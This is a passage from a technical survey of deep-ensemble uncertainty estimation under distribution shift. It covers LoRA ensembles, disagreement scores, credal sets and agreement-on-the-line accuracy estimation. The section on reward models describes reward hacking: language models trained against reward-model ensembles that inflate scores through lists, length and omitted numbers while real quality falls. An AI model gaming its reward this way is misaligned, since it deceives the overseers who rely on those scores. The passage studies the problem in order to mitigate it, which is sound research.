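$$W_m = W_0 + \alpha\, B_m A_m ,$$

where $B_m$ and $A_m$ are thin matrices and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, built five-member ensembles of LLaMA-13b this way. The full model takes 25 gigabytes of storage and each adapter only 30 megabytes.

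Training starts with $B_m = 0$, so all members make identical predictions at first. The random values in $A_m$ and the order of the examples then make their predictions diverge. Either source of randomness alone was enough for a useful ensemble. Data order contributed more, whereas researchers usually find that the initial weights matter most for networks trained from scratch.

Wang and colleagues tested shift in two ways. They fine-tuned on commonsense questions and tested on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and they fine-tuned on some MMLU subjects and tested on others. The ensembles had better NLL and ECE than single adapted models. However, fine-tuning on commonsense questions made the model worse at exam questions, and ensembling did not prevent this forgetting. Averaging would be unlikely to fix it if every member had lost the same knowledge.

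The unshifted results also show that averaging helps little when all members are badly overconfident. The ensemble trained on 411 science and mathematics questions answered 41% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.40. Its NLL was 4.04, worse than the 1.39 obtained by giving the four options equal probability. A very strong weight-decay penalty on $B_m$ prevented such a high NLL, and combining the penalty with ensembling gave the best scores. Strong penalties on changes to the model's predictions, or very early stopping, could remove the benefit of ensembling because they kept all members close to the same pretrained model.

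Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, compared adapters with full fine-tuning for a vision transformer. Their ensembles had 16 members, all from one pretrained network. On unshifted CIFAR-100 images the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, fully fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 0.370 |
| Ensemble, fully fine-tuned | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 0.284 |
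| One network with an adapter | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 0.286 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 0.253 |

The adapter ensemble also kept better accuracy and calibration than the other methods as the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images more strongly. More varied members may not explain this advantage. Mühlematter and colleagues found more disagreement among adapters than among fully fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions, but in the table's CIFAR-100 results the adapters appear to have varied less. The Brier gain from averaging equals the variance of the members' predictions, which was about 0.033 for the adapters and 0.086 for full fine-tuning, if the single networks are typical members. Most of the adapters' advantage on CIFAR-100 was present before any averaging. Averaging even raised their ECE, because the single adapted network was already well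 calibrated.

Results from 2026 mostly agree with these findings. On farm images, *ST-LoRA* reports that adapter ensembles kept a lower ECE than fully trained ensembles as the shift grew, but had 3–5% less overlap between predicted and true regions. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) share more of the weights in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. Their ensemble members all keep the main directions of the pretrained weight matrices but combine them differently. The ensemble adds less than 1% to the number of parameters and performs about as well as an ensemble of separate networks.

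Large shifts remain hard for methods of this kind. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for C-LoRA, a related method that also estimates uncertainty through adapters. After Llama3.1-8B was fine-tuned with C-LoRA on elementary science questions, its ECE was 6.5% on similar questions, but 26% on chemistry and 30% on physics.

### Reward models and a shift that optimization creates

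In the tests so far, the shift was unrelated to the ensemble's errors. Fog, for example, affects images whether or not a classifier gets them wrong. Training a language model on human preferences, however, creates a shift that comes close to selecting for the ensemble's errors.

People first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred one scores higher. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the modelled probability that people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

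$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Engineers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or sample $n$ answers and keep the highest-scoring one ("best-of-$n$"). Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds of answer that were absent from its training data. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

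Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied this with a simulated judge. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters, and much smaller ones, mostly with 44 million parameters, learned from its preferences. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five members that shared a pretrained network and differed only in the initial output layer and the order of the data. The researchers combined the scores in three ways:

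$$\bar r, \qquad \min_m r_m, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M (r_m - \bar r)^2 .$$

With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the judge's final score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain mean led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. With reinforcement learning, these last two methods reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to stop it, which lowered performance.

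The members disagreed more under this shift. The variance among them rose about 2.5-fold during training with noisy labels when the plain mean was used. It rose by only 20% with the variance penalty, because the language model no longer gained from answers on which the members differed. So members that share a pretrained network can still differ enough to be useful.

### Why pretraining seeds helped more

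Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They then compared five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed.

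The table shows the percentage of the time that a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the original language model. The ensembles use the mean score. Each summary is the best of 64 candidates, and each of the assistant's answers is the best of 32.

| Reward model size | Summaries, single | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds | Answers, single | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
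|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The larger model learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as judge, both kinds of ensemble still beat single reward models, but the difference between the two kinds was significant only for summaries.

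The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but they differed once selection had shifted the data. A 3-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 2.88 to the summaries it ranked highest out of 64. Models with the same pretraining seed scored those summaries at 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds scored them at 2.35. The model's score therefore exceeded that of models sharing its pretraining seed by less than half as much as it exceeded that of independently pretrained models. At the two smaller model sizes, the fraction was under a third.

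How a reward model scores summaries depends on features learned in pretraining, so reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share the flaws in those features. The pretraining seed also determined which sample of text each network was trained on, so the benefit of using different pretraining seeds may come from different data as well as different initial weights.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) is consistent with this explanation. One reward network with three output layers performed about as well as an ensemble of three separately fine-tuned models, as we would expect if separate fine-tuning adds little variety.

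### Errors that every reward model shared

Pretraining the members of an ensemble with different seeds did not eliminate reward hacking. With the smallest reward models and a weak penalty on drift, reinforcement learning lowered the evaluator's score for summaries to −1.78 with a single reward model, −1.31 with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed and −0.82 with one that varied the pretraining seed. With a penalty three times as strong, the scores were −0.46, −0.46 and −0.34, respectively.

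Eisenstein and colleagues also found patterns in the outputs that all ensemble members rewarded. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. On that task the two kinds of ensemble hardly differed, probably because all the models rewarded the same simple strategy.

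The members were all trained on the same preference data, and they extrapolated in the same direction far from that data. They disagreed too little there for subtracting their variance to have helped much.

Coste and colleagues probably reached a more optimistic conclusion for several reasons. They used simulated preferences, which may contain fewer shortcuts of this kind, and ran reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps in most experiments, compared with 20,000 in the other study. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the less hopeful view. It proves that optimizing against a growing ensemble leads to the language model that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

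*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates harmless shared errors from harmful ones. Overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount is harmless because it doesn't change which answer wins, but overrating long answers is harmful because it can.

A simple model in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of more members. If $m$ equally good evaluators have errors with correlation $\eta$, they are worth only

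$$\frac{m}{1+\eta(m-1)}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Using separately developed models lowers the correlation but may not lower it enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with the average judgment of four models from different families as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward continued to rise. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, so a panel of only outside models, combined by a more cautious rule than a plain mean, might have delayed the decline.

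## Disagreement as a warning about a single input

Penalizing disagreement among reward models guards against an overrated answer only if the models differ on it. Many other uses of ensembles also rely on disagreement as a warning. Training data force the members to give similar predictions on familiar inputs but constrain them much less elsewhere, so the members should differ on unfamiliar inputs. A system could then pass cases with high disagreement to a person. Disagreement does tend to be higher on unfamiliar images, but each member's own uncertainty often provides much the same information.

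### Scores for one input

Engineers mostly use four scores. A low maximum probability, $\max_k \bar p(k)$, is a warning. The other three scores are the ensemble entropy $H[\bar p]$, the mutual information (ensemble entropy minus average member entropy) and the variance $V$ of the members' probabilities, summed over classes.

Only mutual information and variance measure disagreement alone. Maximum probability and ensemble entropy also reflect how unsure each member is. Abe and colleagues give a split for variance that parallels the one for entropy. With $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p(k)^2$ as the measure of uncertainty,

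$$U(\bar p) = V + \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M U(p_m).$$

Suppose two ensembles, each with two members, classify an image as "cat" or "dog". In ensemble A, both members give "cat" a probability of 0.60. In ensemble B, one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.25.

| Score | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average member entropy | 0.67 | 0.38 |
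| Mutual information | 0 | 0.29 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.245 |

Maximum probability and ensemble entropy cannot distinguish the two ensembles, whereas both disagreement scores can.

Mutual information and variance can also rank inputs differently. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the variance is 0.005, and it is the same if they give 0.001 and 0.101. The mutual information is nearly seven times as high in the second case, because it gives more weight to differences between probabilities near zero.

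### Evidence that disagreement rises on unfamiliar images

To test an uncertainty score, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar images and check how well the score separates them. They usually measure this with AUROC (called AUC in the retinal study), which here is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one.

Zamyatin and colleagues found that the mutual information of their four-member ensembles averaged 0.277 on house numbers, compared with 0.037 on CIFAR-10 images. The ensembles separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 89.3% for single networks. This comparison does not isolate the contribution of disagreement, because a single network has none and the comparison must use a score that both methods have. Disagreement may not have helped, since the mutual information of Monte Carlo dropout also rose, from 0.022 on CIFAR-10 to 0.122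 on house numbers, yet its AUROC was 88.4%, no better than a single network's.

More direct evidence comes from Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, who scored ordinary deep ensembles by mutual information alone. Five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 92.4% against house numbers, 92.3% against pictures of clothing, 89.4% against CIFAR-100, 89.1% against photographs of places and 87.7% against ImageNet. On these datasets, then, disagreement is a fairly good detector by itself. (ImageNet is an awkward choice of unfamiliar data, since it contains many dogs, ships and other things that CIFAR-10 also covers.)

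### What disagreement adds to the members' own uncertainty

Disagreement could rise on shifted images simply because each member's prediction is less certain there. Abe and colleagues (2022) tested this by comparing shifted and unshifted images on which the members' predictions were equally uncertain on average. If unfamiliarity itself makes members disagree, disagreement should still be higher on the shifted images.

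They used ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles. For each image they computed the variance $V$ and the average member uncertainty $u$. They then fitted a curve of expected variance against $u$, separately for the unshifted and the shifted images, and measured the relative gap between the curves:

$$d = \frac{\sum_u \big(\mathbb E_{\text{shifted}}[V \mid u] - \mathbb E_{\text{unshifted}}[V \mid u]\big)}{\sum_u \mathbb E_{\text{unshifted}}[V \mid u]} .$$

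When $u$ was ignored, variance was higher on the shifted data, as earlier studies had found. At a fixed $u$, however, the curves nearly coincided. The gap was about 1% in the main examples, which compared CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10 and ImageNet with ImageNetV2. The result was the same for mutual information. A few combinations of network and corruption had sizeable gaps, such as one DenseNet ensemble under the strongest Gaussian noise, but they followed no consistent pattern.

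Both findings can hold at once. Suppose that $V$ averages 0.05 on images with low member uncertainty and 0.15 on images with high member uncertainty, whether or not the images are shifted. If 10% of unshifted images and 40% of shifted ones are in the high group, the average $V$ rises from 0.06 to 0.09 under shift. Disagreement has risen by half, but someone who already knows how uncertain the members are on an image learns nothing more from it about whether that image is shifted.

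This is a problem for the usual reading of disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and average member uncertainty as aleatoric. On that reading, members should disagree more on an unfamiliar image than on an equally ambiguous familiar one. Abe and colleagues showed that exact Bayesian inference behaves this way in a simple case. They fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, with a noise level that varied along the line. At equal noise levels, the posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where there were no data. They concluded that ensemble members are not faithful samples from a posterior and advised caution in using ensembles to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

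The comparison is not quite like for like, because the Gaussian process was given the true noise level, while a network's uncertainty about an image may come partly from not having learned enough. Holding member uncertainty fixed could then remove some of the epistemic uncertainty that the test was meant to detect. In that case, the experiment is evidence against treating member uncertainty as purely aleatoric, as well as against treating disagreement as all of the epistemic uncertainty.

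Disagreement still has several uses despite this result. The variance equals the gain in Brier score from averaging, and disagreement can help rank inputs by how likely the prediction is to be wrong, as it did for the larger Qwen language models. The result also covers only shifted data, so images from unknown classes need a separate test.

### Images from unknown classes

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether disagreement among five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes helps detect out-of-distribution inputs. The nine out-of-distribution datasets included closely related ImageNet classes, textures, plants and animals, medical images and random noise.

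Besides AUROC, they reported a false positive rate, which is the share of one group misclassified when the threshold classifies 95% of the other group correctly. A lower rate is better. The table also includes energy, a score computed from one network's logits as $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. It is high when all the logits are low. All figures are percentages. iNaturalist is a set of photographs of plants and animals.

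| Score | AUROC, mean of nine | False positives | AUROC, iNaturalist | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 86.0 | 62.1 | 89.6 | 59.2 |
| Single network, energy | 88.6 | 47.7 | 90.8 | 46.2 |
| Ensemble, maximum probability | 86.7 | 63.5 | 90.0 | 59.2 |
| Ensemble entropy | 88.2 | 58.0 | 91.1 | 57.2 |
| Average member entropy | 88.1 | 57.5 | 91.7 | 52.3 |
| Mutual information | 83.5 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 90.1 |
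| Average member energy | 90.2 | 43.4 | 92.4 | 40.1 |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network. Average member entropy, which does not include disagreement, did about as well as ensemble entropy, which does.

Mutual information is high only when members confidently contradict one another. It is low both for an image from an unknown class that leaves every member unsure and for a familiar image on which all members confidently agree, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Xia and Bouganis also found that, at a given average member entropy, mutual information was about the same on familiar and out-of-distribution images, though slightly higher on textures. This extends the finding of Abe and colleagues to images outside the training classes.

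Mutual information was the best score on one dataset, ImageNet-O, whose creators picked out-of-distribution images that a ResNet classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis suspect that the members were individually confident on these images too, which made strong disagreement possible. A similar effect might explain why mutual information worked well for networks trained on CIFAR-10, since it has only ten classes and members are usually confident, but neither group tested this.

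Ensembles still detected unknown classes better than single networks using the same score. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to averaging. Each member's entropy is a detector that makes its own mistakes, and averaging several detectors cancels some of them. This explanation doesn't depend on members disagreeing about the input's class. It also applies to energy, and average member energy was the best score overall. But choosing a better score mattered at least as much as ensembling. A single network with energy slightly outperformed five networks with ensemble entropy and needed a fifth of the computation.

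### Ranges of probabilities

Averaging is not the only way to summarise the members. Credal methods turn their predictions into a set of plausible probabilities. The simplest version takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, and keeps every distribution that stays within those limits:

$$\mathcal K = \Big\{p : \min_m p_m(k) \le p(k) \le \max_m p_m(k) \text{ for all } k,\ \sum_k p(k) = 1\Big\}.$$

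The uncertainty score is the highest entropy in this set minus the lowest. For ensemble B above, the probability of "cat" can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95. Entropy is highest (0.69) at a probability of 0.5 and lowest (0.20) at 0.95, so the score is 0.49. Ensemble A's score is zero. Because the limits depend on the most extreme members, one outlying network can widen the set considerably.

Wang and colleagues also changed the training. Each member learns only from a set share of the examples in each batch, those on which its loss is highest. With five members, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. The hardest examples may come from groups that are rare in training, so the members are meant to represent different degrees of possible shift. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, averaged over the five comparisons with CIFAR-10 listed earlier.

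| Training and score | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, mutual information | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| Ordinary, entropy range | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Hard examples, mutual information | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Hard examples, entropy range | 92.9 | 93.5 |

Changing the score and changing the training each added one to two points. Doubling the number of members added only 0.4 to 0.7 points, so an engineer with five trained networks gains more from changing the score than from training five more networks.

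The table makes the evidence for the new training method look clearer than it is. In the 20-member version, one member trains on every example and should match an ordinary network. Yet every member was at least 95.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary networks averaged 94.3%, so some other difference in training may explain part of the gain. Changing the smallest share from 50% to 90% also made almost no difference, which is surprising if the benefit comes from simulating a wide range of shifts.

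Wang and colleagues also tested five-member ensembles on Camelyon17 tissue images from hospitals whose scanners produced none of the training images. They rejected the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, and their method did best on this test. With an older credal method, accuracy fell as they rejected more images.

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, build the intervals from a single trained network. They raise or lower one class's logit by the same amount on all the training data until the likelihood of the training labels falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. The resulting probabilities are the ends of that class's interval. With a fraction of 95%, average AUROC on the same five comparisons was 86.7%, against 92.2% for the credal version of an ordinary ensemble of ten. Training took 36 minutes, compared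 with almost six hours for the ensemble.

In the study by Hofman and colleagues, going from five members to ten raised the average by 0.8 points for the ordinary credal ensemble, but by about three points for a credal method based on Bayesian networks, which started at only 83.3%. Hofman and colleagues caution that detection results are only a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

### Disagreement in large networks

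Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, tested what happens to disagreement when each member is itself an ensemble. He trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into equal groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. He averaged the predictions within each group and used mutual information to measure disagreement between groups. Disagreement shrank as the groups grew, and detection of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs became slightly worse.

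The total disagreement among the 24 networks had not changed, because it splits exactly:

$$\text{total} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{average disagreement within groups}.$$

Averages over larger groups differ less from one another, so more of the total disagreement is within the groups, where the score does not measure it.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves somewhat like such a group, because its layers combine many units whose differences cancel. He trained ensembles of ten small fully connected networks on MNIST and found that disagreement fell as he widened the layers, although accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement fell on images of clothing and house numbers as well as on handwritten digits. This fits the theory of random-feature models, in which ensemble members converge on the same prediction as they become wider.

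In this experiment, AUROC for separating digits from clothing rose slightly with width, even though disagreement fell. AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, so lower scores need not reduce it. However, an alarm set at a fixed level of disagreement using narrow networks would miss more cases after a switch to wide ones. Kirsch also cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection by similar networks became markedly worse on CIFAR-10.

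Kirsch searched one of the widest MNIST networks for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified digits well, to see whether the network contained hidden variety. These ten subnetworks recovered much of the missing disagreement, but their ensemble entropy detected clothing less well than the original network's entropy did. The experiment shows that differing classifiers can be extracted from a wide network. This is compatible with the hypothesis that averaging inside the network causes the collapse but, as Kirsch acknowledges, does not establish it.

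### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

If every member gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, mutual information and variance are zero and the credal set contains a single prediction, whether the image shows a cat or a fox. Every disagreement score is calculated from the members' predictions, so it cannot distinguish between two inputs that produce the same predictions.

Such agreement is likely when the members share a cause of error, such as a misleading background or a common pretrained network. It probably explains the deep ensemble's most confident errors on the Indian retinal images.

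Intervals built from one network can fail in the same way. Hofman and colleagues applied their method to BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions. BiomedCLIP misclassified one photograph of a melanoma with high confidence and narrow intervals. The general-purpose CLIP model classified the same photograph correctly but with more uncertainty, even though it was much less accurate than BiomedCLIP on skin images overall.

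Detecting these cases requires information that the predictions do not contain. One option is a score based on a network's internal features for an image, like the one Gustafsson and colleagues used to reject heart scans. Such a score can flag an image that looks unusual even if all members would agree on its class. Hofman and colleagues tested a method of this kind, deep deterministic uncertainty, on a single CIFAR-10 network. Its AUROC for detecting ImageNet images was 96.9%, compared with 89.0% for a 20-member credal ensemble. For pictures of clothing, its AUROC was 89.2%, below the ensemble's 95.2%.

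## Disagreement as an estimate of error on a whole dataset

If all members confidently make the same error on an image, no disagreement score can reveal it. But someone who moves a classifier to a new hospital may only need to know its overall accuracy there. There are usually many unlabelled scans and few labels, so it would help to be able to estimate the drop in accuracy using only several networks and a batch of unlabelled scans.

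Concept shift can change the correct labels without changing the scans, so each method must rely on an assumption about how the networks' predictions relate to the true labels on the new data.

### Two training runs

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and counted how often the two predicted different classes. If each network has an error rate of $\epsilon$, this disagreement rate can be anything from 0, if they make identical errors, to $2\epsilon$, if they never err on the same input. In practice it was close to $\epsilon$. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds even when both networks train on the same data, which one would expect to make them disagree much less.

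The table gives averages, in per cent, for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training data | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Initial weights | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Data order | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so the last two rows apply to them. In those rows, disagreement between the networks slightly underestimates their error. Across the experiments with shared data, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

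Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the runs' votes are calibrated. Let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of all possible training runs that predict class $k$ for input $x$. The condition, class-wise calibration, is that for every class $k$ and every share $q$,

$$P\big(Y = k \mid \tilde h_k(X) = q\big) = q .$$

If 80% of runs predict "cat" on each of 100 photographs of cats and dogs, two random runs disagree on $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the photographs on average. If the votes are also calibrated, 80 of the photographs show cats. The average run is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is also $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$. The two rates are equal only over the whole group, because the disagreement rate is 32% on every photograph, while the error rate is 20% on each cat and 80% on each dog.

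The theorem holds on shifted test data only if the votes are calibrated on that data. Suppose the votes stay at 80% "cat" while only 60 of the 100 photographs show cats. Disagreement is still 32%, but the error rate is now 44%.

Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement under dataset shift on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on one style and tested them on the others. Disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

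### The objection from calibration

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on the new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the note. They had also proved that disagreement and error differ by at most a measure of calibration error, but computing that bound also requires labels.

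The condition is also least reliable where the estimate matters most. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images worsened as they included images on which the models disagreed more. Calibration was worse overall on the shifted images of CINIC-10.

Their simpler proof also shows that the theorem has little to do with ensembles. The expected disagreement between two runs is

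$$1 - \mathbb E\Big[\sum_k \tilde h_k(X)^2\Big],$$

which depends only on the vote shares. The same result holds for one calibrated network if one draws two labels at random from its probabilities. Disagreement between predicted labels therefore measures overall uncertainty, including ambiguity in the images, and not epistemic uncertainty alone.

Kirsch and Gal nevertheless found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, even on CINIC-10. So the empirical pattern is more dependable than the theory offered to explain it. A method could use this linear relation without assuming that the error and disagreement rates are equal.

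### Agreement-on-the-line

Under many shifts, networks' accuracy on shifted data follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on unshifted data, but fitting that line requires labelled shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same class, follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate shifted accuracy from unshifted accuracy.

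The procedure starts with a set of networks, labelled unshifted data and unlabelled shifted data. One measures the agreement of every pair of networks on both datasets and fits

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{unshifted}}) + b ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relation straighter. Putting a network's unshifted accuracy into the same formula gives an estimate of its shifted accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, for example, the fit gave $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, so the formula gives 1.205, or 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

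This simple version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Write $\alpha_i$ for network $i$'s transformed accuracy and $g_{ij}$ for its transformed agreement with network $j$, with a prime for shifted data. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then for every pair

$$\frac{\alpha_i' + \alpha_j'}{2} = g_{ij}' + a\left(\frac{\alpha_i + \alpha_j}{2} - g_{ij}\right).$$

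Only $\alpha_i'$ and $\alpha_j'$ are unknown. Three or more networks give enough equations to solve for all the shifted accuracies by least squares.

The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points. Average confidence uses a network's mean confidence as its predicted accuracy. Thresholded confidence sets a confidence cutoff so that the share of unshifted examples below it equals the network's error rate on those examples, then uses the share of shifted examples below the cutoff as the predicted error rate. Plain agreement uses the agreement rate as the predicted accuracy, as in the earlier work.

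| Shifted data | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 66.2 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| FMoW | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| RxRx1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

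(The paper doesn't explain the 66.2, which is far out of line with the other results.)

ALine-D usually gave the most accurate estimates, though they were often only slightly better than those from thresholded confidence. Thresholded confidence did worst on networks with low accuracy on the shifted data, where ALine-D remained reliable.

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a straight line, and ALine-D's estimates were off by about five points. A line explained only 23% and 42% of the variation in agreement, compared with at least 97% on the six shifts where the method worked and the paper reports the fit. An engineer can therefore see without labels that the estimate is suspect, which the rival methods do not allow. This check is based on results from about twenty benchmarks, and nobody has proved that a linear trend in agreement implies one in accuracy. On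 CIFAR-10.2 both trends were almost perfectly linear, but their slopes differed significantly (0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy), which may explain the larger error there. For random forests and other models that are not neural networks, the two lines generally do not match.

The method also needs networks of varied accuracy. Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for most other shifts. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble have nearly equal accuracy, so their points on the plot would be too close together to determine a slope reliably. Saving copies of one network during training provides the necessary spread with little extra computation. With such copies, ALine-D's average error was 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

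### Fine-tuned networks

Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model may agree too much under shift for this method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making them differ: different random initial weights in the output layer, a different data order, and a different random tenth of the training data. It also varies the length of training to get networks of different accuracy.

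The next table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 14.6% on a true accuracy of 50% is 7.3 percentage points. The CIFAR-10-C networks are output layers trained on frozen CLIP features. The others are fully fine-tuned language models, tested on question answering with Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, and on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

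| What varies | CIFAR-10-C | Amazon | Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial output layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data subset | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The line relating agreement on shifted data to agreement on unshifted data reliably matched the line for accuracy only when the networks differed in their random output layers. With the other two sources of variety, the networks agreed almost as much on shifted data as on unshifted data, so the line fitted to agreement predicted too small a drop in accuracy. The source of variety mattered much less for networks trained from scratch.

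Combining language models from different families (OPT, GPT and Llama) also worked. On the Reddit questions, ALine-D's error was 3.6%, against 19.1% for thresholded confidence. For image classifiers built on CLIP, the advantage was less consistent, and on ImageNetV2 thresholded confidence was clearly better, with an error of 3.0% against 8.4%. These comparisons exclude every shift on which agreement did not closely follow a line, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The method also failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

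### Harmful and harmless shifts

A hospital may not need an accuracy estimate if it can get a warning when accuracy has dropped. Many statistical tests detect that new inputs differ from old ones, but such a difference may not affect accuracy. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained a small network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. It was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees. A good test of the inputs would detect a shift to digits all rotated by 10 degrees, but that shift would barely affect this network's accuracy.

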